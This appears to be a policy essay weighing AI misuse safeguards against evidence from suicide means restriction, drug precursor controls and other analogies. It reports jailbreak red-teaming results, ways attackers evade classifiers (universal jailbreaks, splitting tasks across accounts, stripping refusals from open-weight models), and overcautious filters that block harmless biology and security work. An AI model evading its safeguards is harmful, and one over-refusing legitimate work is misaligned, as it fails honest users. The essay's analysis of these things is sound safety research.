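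Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the change in the gas supply. He thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have caused such a fall. But he also found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups.

The results from other countries are more mixed. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. The table shows some of its figures, in deaths per 100,000 people a year. It gives only percentages for England and Wales, because the review's rates there are about twice what the number of deaths implies.

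| Place, product and years | Suicides by the restricted method | All suicides |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, gas, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 85% lower | 33% lower |
| Scotland, gas, 1962 to 1975 | 4.2 to 0.2 | 9.1 to 8.2 |
| Netherlands, gas, 1962 to 1973 | 1.4 to 0.04 | 6.6 to 8.6 |
| South Korea, pesticides, 2011 to 2013 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 34.9 to 30.3 |
| Sri Lanka, pesticides, 2011 to 2015 | 8.5 to 4.2 | 18.3 to 14.3 |

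The Netherlands is the critic's best case, because gas suicides almost disappeared there and the overall rate still rose by 31%. But suicides by other methods rose by 3.4 per 100,000, while gas suicides fell by less than 1.4. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched, more than half of the increase in other methods must have had another cause. Clarke and Mayhew conclude in *Crime as Opportunity* that a coincidental rise in other methods masked the benefit in both Scotland and the Netherlands. They may be right, but the totals alone can't rule out that everyone switched and something else also raised the rate.

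In Britain, unemployment was one plausible cause of changes in suicide by means other than gas. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between the two from 1955 to 1980. They suspected that the link was complex and largely indirect. Two series that both drift upwards will also often correlate, even if neither affects the other.

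Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines. If people always switched methods, each fall in deaths by the restricted method would come with an equal rise in deaths by other methods, and a line through the data should have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% range of −0.25 to 0.14, so they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in the others. When deaths by other methods vary widely for unrelated reasons, a line fitted in that direction will be fairly flat even if many people switch. The median changes are better evidence. Deaths by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, and deaths by other methods also fell, by a median of 0.09.

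### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the mid-1990s, at 47 per 100,000, and pesticides accounted for about 80% of the deaths. By then the government had begun to ban the most toxic products, and it banned three more in stages between 2008 and 2011, but farmers could still buy other pesticides.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, compared the years after the later bans with the trend before them. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted. Suicides by other methods were higher than predicted, by 394 in the paper's table and by 645 in its text. A separate estimate for all suicides, which fits the table better, gives 495 fewer deaths than expected. So the reduction in all suicides was roughly half the reduction in pesticide suicides.

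This partly supports the critic. Some people probably switched to another method, and counting only pesticide deaths would have overstated the benefit about twofold. But the objection holds only if the net saving was zero, and it was several hundred lives in one year. *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* reports that suicide has fallen by 70% since the mid-1990s, with an estimated 93,000 deaths prevented, mostly by the bans. The suicide rate is still well above the global average.

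Farmers are the honest users in this case. Knipe and colleagues found that average rice yields rose over the period they studied, though yields might have risen further without the bans.

Some restrictions may make people less safe. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 79,780 hospital patients. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the share of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. Bans on products of low toxicity weren't associated with fewer self-poisonings, and the share of patients who died went up after them. A likely explanation is that some people turned to something more dangerous, which would make this a real case of perversity, where a measure worsens the harm it was meant to reduce. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* explains that the effect of substitution depends on how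 dangerous the restricted method is, how dangerous the person's next choice is, and how strong the intention is.

### Barriers on bridges

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 earlier systematic reviews. In one that the researchers rated as high quality, deaths at bridges and similar sites fell by an average of 91% after barriers were built. They caution that the reviews draw repeatedly on a small number of sites, and that 12 of the 20 were in the lowest quality category.

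The evidence on other sites is less reassuring than the figures for the bridges themselves. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* describes a meta-analysis in which deaths fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at sites nearby, for a net fall of 28%. If the net figure combines the other two, there were about four extra deaths nearby for every ten that the barriers prevented. Steeg and colleagues cite another analysis that estimated a 46% rise at other sites. That rise was not statistically significant, as the range of uncertainty ran from a small fall to more than a doubling.

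After engineers added a barrier to the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, suicides there stopped, and *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports no evidence of an increase at other jumping sites in Victoria. Results have been less consistent for barriers that cover only part of a bridge. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* covers four bridges. Deaths fell by 63% at one and 74% at another, with no clear change at the other two.

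The newest figures come from the Golden Gate Bridge, where builders finished a $224 million system of steel nets in January 2024, according to KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*. The journalist John Branch, in *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*, reports that the bridge had averaged about 30 suicides a year for decades. There were eight in 2024 (down 73%), four in 2025 (down 87%) and one early in 2026. Denis Mulligan, who runs the bridge, said the authorities had acknowledged from the start that "nothing's 100%". Staff and others also stopped 94 people in 2025, about half the earlier average for such interventions, so fewer people may now be going there to die. The figures don't show whether some people went elsewhere instead.

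An older study suggests that most people who are stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge don't later kill themselves another way. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 90% were still alive or had died of natural causes, in many cases decades later. Someone had intervened in person in every case, which may have done more good than a net would. But Seiden's figure still shows that people who lose one chance don't always find another.

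### A vaccine that works for some people

Partial measures have an extra advantage against infectious disease. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

Take a disease with a reproduction number of 3 when nobody is immune. Suppose that 90% of people receive a vaccine that fully protects 60% of recipients and does nothing for the rest. That makes 54% of the population immune, so the reproduction number falls to

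3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 1.38,

and the disease still spreads. With a vaccine that protects 80% of recipients, it falls to

3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.84,

and the disease dies out. More than a quarter of the population still has no immunity, either because they weren't vaccinated or because the vaccine didn't work for them, but an outbreak will usually end before it reaches them. At 90% coverage, the vaccine has to protect about 74% of recipients to get below the threshold.

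The weaker vaccine is still very useful. In the simplest model of an epidemic, in which everybody mixes at random, the disease would eventually infect about 94% of an unvaccinated population. With the 60% vaccine, it would infect about 23%.

Misuse of AI has no clear counterpart to the threshold. One person's fraud doesn't normally make the next person want to commit fraud. Jailbreaks do pass from person to person, but a single post can reach everyone who wants one, so blocking most of the people who might share it won't make it die out. Improving a safeguard so that it stops 80% of attempts instead of 60% halves the number that get through, but shouldn't be expected to do more than that. The closest equivalent to a threshold is the point at which an attack stops being profitable.

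### Swiss cheese and holes that nobody is looking for

The British psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents in places with many precautions, such as hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants. Each precaution is a slice of cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse misreading a label at the end of a long shift. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers built in long before, such as two drugs in nearly identical packaging. Reason advised repairing the precautions instead of just blaming whoever made the last mistake.

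In 2020 the Australian virologist Ian Mackay adapted the Swiss cheese model to Covid-19, with slices for distancing, masks, ventilation, testing, vaccines and other precautions. It was a good answer to people who argued that masks were pointless because some virus gets through them. A mask that stops some of the virus is worth wearing, particularly if the room is also well ventilated.

Critics of using the Swiss cheese model in security object that its holes line up by chance. Nurses don't search for the combination of errors that will kill a patient, and viruses don't search masks for gaps, although variants that partly escape people's immunity do spread faster. A slice that is 1% hole will stop 99 out of 100 darts thrown at random, but none thrown by someone who can see the hole and has good aim. Attackers also look for a single hole that goes through several slices. The model still works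 reasonably well for people who try the obvious request once or twice and then give up.

### Drug makers who adapt

Illegal drug makers are a closer comparison, because they do look for ways around restrictions. To make methamphetamine, they need precursor chemicals that also have lawful uses, including in cold medicines. The US government has repeatedly tried to cut off the supply.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied the effects of a mid-1995 effort to cut the supply of methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. But property and violent crime, which are among the harms people most associate with drugs, did not fall substantially despite the large drop in supply.

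The effect didn't last. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen. If admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over those eighteen months, the effort prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

The computer security specialist Adam Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, took the study as further proof that the war on drugs is futile. He quotes its conclusion, where Dobkin and Nicosia call the operation possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success of its kind. They credit the small number of companies that supplied the precursors, and thought the success might be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources. Halving hospital admissions, even briefly, doesn't seem futile. But the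 study does show that one action against suppliers who can adapt may work for months rather than years, and that somebody has to be ready to act again.

Later controls were less effective. Many states restricted sales of the cold medicines, and Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014) that this reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug, apparently because users could get it from other states. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule that required a prescription for the medicines. They concluded that the rule can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the drug's price and didn't expect much effect on use.

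The futility argument is close to correct about these later laws' effect on drug use. The restrictions inconvenienced people with colds and barely affected drug users. But the laws may have helped people living near home laboratories, which can catch fire and contaminate houses. A measure that fails at its main purpose can still reduce a different harm, but its supporters should then defend it on those grounds.

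Sri Lanka's pesticide ban differs from drug controls in that nobody has a business in getting around such a ban for people in a crisis. Drug makers earn money by finding a new source, and one who succeeds can supply thousands of customers who did nothing to get around the controls.

### Does protection make people careless?

A measure can also lose some of its value because people feel safer and take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman made the classic case in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He compared American road deaths after new car safety rules in the 1960s with the number expected from earlier trends. He concluded that the rules hadn't reduced total deaths, because drivers took more risks and the additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

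Later evidence on seat belts doesn't support so strong a claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) analyzed data on seat belt use in each American state. They found that greater use reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The benefit was considerably smaller than the government had estimated, so Peltzman was right to distrust official figures.

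KTVU reports that head-on collisions killed 16 people on the Golden Gate Bridge between 1970 and 2015. There have been no head-on collisions since the authorities installed a movable barrier between the two directions of traffic. Drivers now go faster, and minor accidents have increased slightly, but the added risk has not cancelled the benefit.

Safeguards on AI models don't protect attackers, so there is no reason to expect them to make attackers bolder. Developers are more likely to respond to safeguards by taking more risk. If a company releases a powerful model only because it trusts its safeguards, the release may add to total harm even though the safeguards prevent most of the misuse. That is a good reason to test safeguards before relying on them, but not to remove them from a model that is already on sale.

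### How far the comparison goes

The figures for bridges and pesticides are weak evidence of how many attackers a classifier will stop. One reason is that suicidal crises are often short. The Los Angeles Times cites a study of survivors aged 13 to 34 in which nearly half had deliberated for less than 20 minutes, so an obstacle that holds for an hour may be enough. Some misuse of AI is probably impulsive too, such as when someone wants to make a fake image of a former partner after an argument. But a gang that lives on extortion will still want to extort people after a delay.

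People who want to misuse a model can also learn from one another, as drug makers do, so a safeguard that nobody updates will probably lose its effect much faster than a bridge barrier. Developers of closed models can respond within days or weeks, faster than most governments can pass a new precursor law.

This way of calculating benefit applies to AI safeguards better than the numbers do. In Sri Lanka, researchers could calculate the benefit of the bans by subtracting the extra deaths by other methods from the deaths the bans prevented. The same calculation would settle much of the argument about AI safeguards, but there is no equivalent of a death register for AI misuse. A developer can count the requests it blocked and the accounts it closed, but it usually can't see whether the user gave up, tried another model or did the job without one.

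## How much do safeguards on AI models slow down misuse?

No study has compared how much people misuse an AI model with its safeguards and without them. To run one, a developer would have to offer a dangerous model without safeguards to some of its customers and find out what they did with it. Instead, developers and governments get skilled testers to attack the safeguards, and use the time the testers take as a proxy for how real attackers would behave. These times are fairly direct evidence of how hard a safeguard is to break, but much less direct evidence of how much harm it prevents.

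### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. According to the report, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked, which supports the critic's claim that safeguards can be evaded.

But some systems took far longer to break than others. In one comparison, the testers tried to get two leading models to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the safeguards on the model released six months later took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

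In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the AISI researcher Xander Davies gave more figures from his team's testing. The times in the table are for experts looking for a universal jailbreak, and all but one are for biological misuse.

| What differed | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
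| Kind of request (same model) | about 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | about 5 hours, for biological misuse |

Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary published with the talk.

UK AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much work developers put into their defences and which models they choose to give the strongest ones. Some classifiers detect only one kind of misuse, and some systems answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. UK AISI also suggests that a subject is easier to guard when it has few harmless uses, because a strict filter then obstructs fewer legitimate users.

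This unevenness explains some of the disagreement about whether safeguards work. As Davies points out, a company can report that its new model is very robust while people on social media quickly get it to produce something toxic. Both may be right, because they are testing different things.

In data from a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models tended to resist attacks only slightly better. The institute compared the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. Differences in capability therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness, which is far too little to explain a fortyfold change in six months.

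The effect of a seven-hour delay depends on who is trying to get past the safeguard. In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, the casual ones were willing to spend 20 hours on average. If everyone had to find their own way past the safeguard, an extra 10 minutes would reduce the number of casual misusers who finish by less than 1%, and an extra 7 hours would reduce it by 30%. But 7 hours is how long an expert needed, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. If a novice needed 70 hours, the number of casual misusers who finish would fall by 97%. In the determined group, 70 hours would stop only about 3% of those who would otherwise finish.

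Davies calls the time it takes to break a model a "pretty rough metric". It probably overstates how easily most people could do it, since his team does this for a living and doesn't risk arrest. But it may understate the danger, because there are many more attackers than testers, and anyone who copies a published jailbreak can skip the work of finding one. Davies also says his team's methods have become more sophisticated every time the defences have improved, and he expects determined attackers to adapt in the same way.

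### Tests of newer classifiers

The AISI figures cover models released up to October 2025. Developers have rebuilt their safeguards since then, and most of the evidence about the new ones comes from the developers themselves.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, were trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what its models should and shouldn't help with. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also ran a bounty programme challenging people to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

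*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presented a replacement that screens conversations in two stages. The first is a check that needs very little computing time. It examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block it. The first check can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little more computing time and the user never notices. The stronger classifier also looks at the request and the answer together, which makes it harder to hide a harmful exchange by making each half look innocent.

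According to Anthropic, testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get past versions of the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of real use with one of the company's models, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds about 1% to running costs.

These results suggest that a developer can make a safeguard stronger and also less annoying for honest users, but they come from the company that sells the product. The ratio of one vulnerability to 198,000 attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's chances, because somebody who finds a vulnerability can use it repeatedly until the developer closes it. The 1,700 hours are more informative, but they are a total for many testers and many attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with AISI's 7 hours.

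The rate of false positives is probably also low because these safeguards are mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most people never ask an AI model about anything similar. At a rate of one in 2,000 across all users, false positives could still be a serious nuisance to a virologist.

Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Although it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, it chose to block many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

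By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is less impressive for biology, because a filter that blocks nearly every question on a subject hardly has to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and potentially dangerous research. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work.

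The change in August shows why a robustness figure means little without a false-positive figure. A developer that reports that nobody could break its filter should also report how many harmless requests the filter blocked in the same test.

A test also measures only the misuse within its scope. Anthropic describes fraud and scams that don't involve hacking as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. Even a perfect result for the cybersecurity classifiers would therefore not show whether a scammer could get help writing to victims.

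### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders had a larger part in testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of test, which gave noticeably different results.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra without its surrounding classifiers, the model refused 97.3% of jailbreak attempts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cybersecurity, the figure rose from 59% to 91.5%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the attempts with automated attackers instructed to get past earlier models. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI generated half the attempts with an attacker it hadn't used in training Astra.

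OpenAI also ran automated attacks against Astra together with its other safeguards. In one part of this work, just running Astra took about 200,000 hours of processor time. Old jailbreaks and variations on them no longer produced a working attack in OpenAI's tests, but the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has added protections against them. The automated attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which real users can't see, so an outsider would presumably find the same weaknesses more slowly.

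Four private security firms then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They had more access than an ordinary customer, including information about which part of the system had blocked them. But OpenAI set the criteria, and it has worked with these firms over several launches. That experience makes them better testers, though they may also be more lenient if they want to be invited back.

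The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured both kinds of error with the same set of questions. The table shows its results for Astra and the earlier model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got through roughly halved, from 33.8% to 17.1%, which is a real improvement in security. But the share of harmless requests that Astra refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, which made it less useful to honest users.

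SecureBio's figure is also well below OpenAI's own finding that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests. The two organizations used different questions and may have used different standards for a safe response. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it also noted that the answers that got through varied in how risky they were. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the safeguards worked much better than SecureBio's result suggests.

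Another of OpenAI's tests comes closest to comparing the same model with and without a safeguard. Verified security professionals can apply for Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with looser rules. On tasks that involved writing code to prove that a vulnerability is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary rules and 92% under the looser ones. For simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

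Safeguards therefore make an enormous difference to someone who asks openly and gives up when refused. Nobody in this test tried to get around them, so it doesn't show how much they hinder someone who does. These tasks are ordinary work for security professionals, so the same figures also measure what an honest professional loses without verified access.

Government testers are less likely to want a developer's repeat business, but they depend on developers for access. AISI has been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, in work that isn't tied to a single launch. Anthropic gave government researchers early versions of its systems in 2025 and changed its defences in response to their findings. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get to test the company's latest model before its release in September 2026. The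 institute can still look for weaknesses after a release, but by then attackers can too.

### Are the answers still useful after a bypass?

Most of these tests count a jailbreak as successful if the model stops refusing. AISI cautions that a model's compliance "may not be indicative of risk", since the answer might be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow. The tricks that get a request past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax.

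Anthropic used GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA questions, to measure how jailbreaking affects a model's accuracy. Its model normally answered 74% of the questions correctly, but some jailbreaking methods reduced that to as low as 32%. Guessing among the four possible answers would get 25%, so the worst method cut the model's advantage over guessing from 49 percentage points to 7. A novice who relied on those answers would be wrong about two-thirds of the time and wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

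This seems to contradict UK AISI's finding that jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. But the institute's testers were looking for jailbreaks that preserved accuracy, and some of their published times are for how long it took to find one. Anthropic tested a range of methods and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely. It concluded that attackers could probably develop methods that lose less.

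So a skilled person can apparently avoid most of the jailbreak tax by working on the jailbreak for longer, while someone who settles for the first method that works may get the full reduction in answer quality. The tax is therefore mostly part of evasion cost, and it falls hardest on people with little skill or patience. It is also a benefit of safeguards that the uplift model leaves out, since Clymer and colleagues assumed that anyone who persists will get answers as good as the unguarded model's.

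Developers have begun to consider this when judging how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI's criteria for Astra covered both whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden help and how much it weakened the model. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score for capability gain if only some of the model's answers work and only an expert can tell which, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise he wanted from the model.

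### Uplift limits what a safeguard can save

Even an unbreakable safeguard can only withhold the help a model would have given. If that help makes no difference to whether someone succeeds, withholding it prevents no harm.

In the earlier notation, where R_none is the harm that people would do without the model, the harm that a safeguard prevents is

H₀ − H₁ = (H₀ − R_none) − (H₁ − R_none).

The first bracket is the uplift from the unguarded model, and the second is the uplift that remains with the safeguard. A perfect refusal reduces the second to zero, so the most it can prevent is the first. Among the thousand would-be misusers, refusals could have prevented at most the 572 successes that the unguarded model added.

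Monitoring can prevent more harm than the model could have added. If a company notices a gang using its model to plan a crime that the gang could have committed without AI, and the police then arrest them, the world is safer than it would have been with no model at all.

Researchers have measured uplift most carefully for laboratory biology, with mixed results. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of 153 novices in which access to language models didn't appear to help. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

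But if the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, such small numbers are compatible with a model making novices anywhere from much less likely to succeed to nearly three times as likely. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

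UK AISI found a large effect on an easier task, writing instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Among people without a scientific background, those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 54% of the AI group would have done so.

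The two results are reasonably consistent if models are better at telling novices what to do than at helping them do it. Somebody with a feasible plan still has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. AISI says models are becoming useful for this practical work too, and that novices in its internal studies managed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, which may be because the model helped them or because the keenest people both asked more questions and took more care.

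Low uplift is a better argument for critics of safeguards than a list of jailbreaks. If novices with an unguarded model do no better in the laboratory than novices without one, a biology filter aimed at novices prevents almost nothing, even if nobody gets past it. But this argument applies only to a particular model and can quickly go out of date. By August 2026, Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant help with biological weapons that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic made this assessment itself, while defending restrictions that annoyed its customers. If it's correct, a filter on Fable 5 could prevent far more harm than a filter on the models of 2025 did.

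Fable 5's fallbacks are a practical example of the limit. Since August 2026, when a biology request triggers the classifier, Opus 5 has answered it instead. Opus 5 has its own safeguards but is less capable in biology, so the classifier mainly withholds Fable 5's extra capability. Withholding it makes a large difference for tasks that only Fable 5 can do, but none for tasks that both models do equally well.

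### What happens to people who are blocked

Developers also publish reports on the real misuse they discover, such as the Chinese hacking campaign. These reports leave out everyone who escaped notice or never tried because they expected to fail, so they can't show how well safeguards work.

The number of reported cases is a poor guide to how well safeguards work, for the same reason. A company that improves its monitoring will catch more people and have more to report, even if misuse is falling. A critic who cites a rise in cases as evidence that safeguards are failing could therefore be wrong, as could a company that cites a fall as evidence that they work.

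The reports would be more useful if they covered what people did after a company blocked or banned them. OpenAI evidently expects some of them to come back. In its plans for Astra, the company assumes that attackers will make repeated attempts, split a harmful project across several accounts so that each part looks acceptable, and take over the accounts of trusted users.

Depending on how suspicious an account looks, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, apply stricter rules to it, ask the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. These measures make a second attempt harder than the first, but the hours a tester takes to get around safeguards usually don't reflect that. OpenAI admits that the measures are coarse and sometimes affect people doing valuable defensive work.

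Developers could learn more by tracking what people do on their services after a request is blocked. If most people whose requests look clearly malicious stop asking, the safeguard is probably deterring some of them, unless they have all moved to another company's model. It probably isn't deterring them if most return within an hour under another name.

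## What is a safeguard worth when unguarded models are available?

Someone refused by one AI model doesn't have to get around its safeguards if another model will help. Developers have a harder time preventing this kind of switching than fixing safeguards that people get around. Anthropic could train a new classifier after Amazon's researchers got around the old one, but no company can fix a model that someone else has published.

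### Models without their refusals

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of open-weight models. According to The Irish Times, which carried the report, the journalists removed the trained refusals from a Meta model in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Meta had released its model in late 2024, so it was far behind the best models of 2026, and the altered models' answers weren't necessarily correct or useful.

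Most people don't need even those 10 minutes, because others have already published models with the safeguards removed. The maker of the removal software told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He is the only source for both figures. The number of people who downloaded the models is also far lower than 13 million, and many of them probably wanted nothing worse than a model that would write violent fiction. Still, if only one download in a thousand went to somebody with bad intentions, that would be 13,000 downloads. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on making such models safer, Stephen Casper put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

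Google told the Financial Times that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before release. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't publish versions it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient protections. The decision to publish matters so much because nobody can reverse it.

### Paying the lower of two costs

In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, the safeguard added 30 hours to a 10-hour task and cut the number who finish from 626 to 178. That calculation assumed that nobody switched models. A sensible misuser would compare the evasion cost, E, with the extra cost of using a substitute, S, and pay whichever is lower. The safeguard then adds only

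min(E, S)

hours to the task. The table keeps E at 30 hours and varies S.

| Extra hours with the substitute | Casual misusers who finish | Determined misusers who finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 576 | 49.8 | 626 |
| 5 | 449 | 49.6 | 498 |
| 15 | 272 | 49.4 | 322 |
| 30 or more | 129 | 49.0 | 178 |

If the substitute is as good as the guarded model and takes no extra time to use, the safeguard prevents no successes, and the critic is right. If using the substitute adds 15 hours, the safeguard still roughly halves the number who finish, but it prevents 304 successes instead of 448.

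Once using an unguarded model is quicker than evading the safeguard, strengthening the safeguard stops no more people. If a developer raised the time needed to evade it from 30 hours to 300, there would still be 322 people who finished, and the safeguard would probably block more honest users. Testers who measured only how long the safeguard took to break would report a tenfold improvement.

Someone who switches to a substitute has to find the model, get it to run, pay for computing power and put up with worse answers. Money doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

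Criminals can also use an open model without being monitored, an advantage that the hours don't capture. Some people would choose an open model for that reason even if closed models never refused a request. Safeguards on closed models don't affect these people, except that monitoring may have driven them to a weaker tool.

The example also represents a worse model as just a slower one. If the substitute can't do the task however long someone works at it, S is effectively infinite, and only the effort needed to evade the safeguard matters.

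### How far behind are the substitutes?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated multi-step cyberattacks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested the same model and reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, dated 16 October, which covers GLM-5.3, the model that helped Õunapuu when Claude wouldn't.

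| Measured by | Subject | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

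Individual test results can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities. But it scored lower than both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, which is closer to what a criminal needs. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, in a way they can't for a private one.

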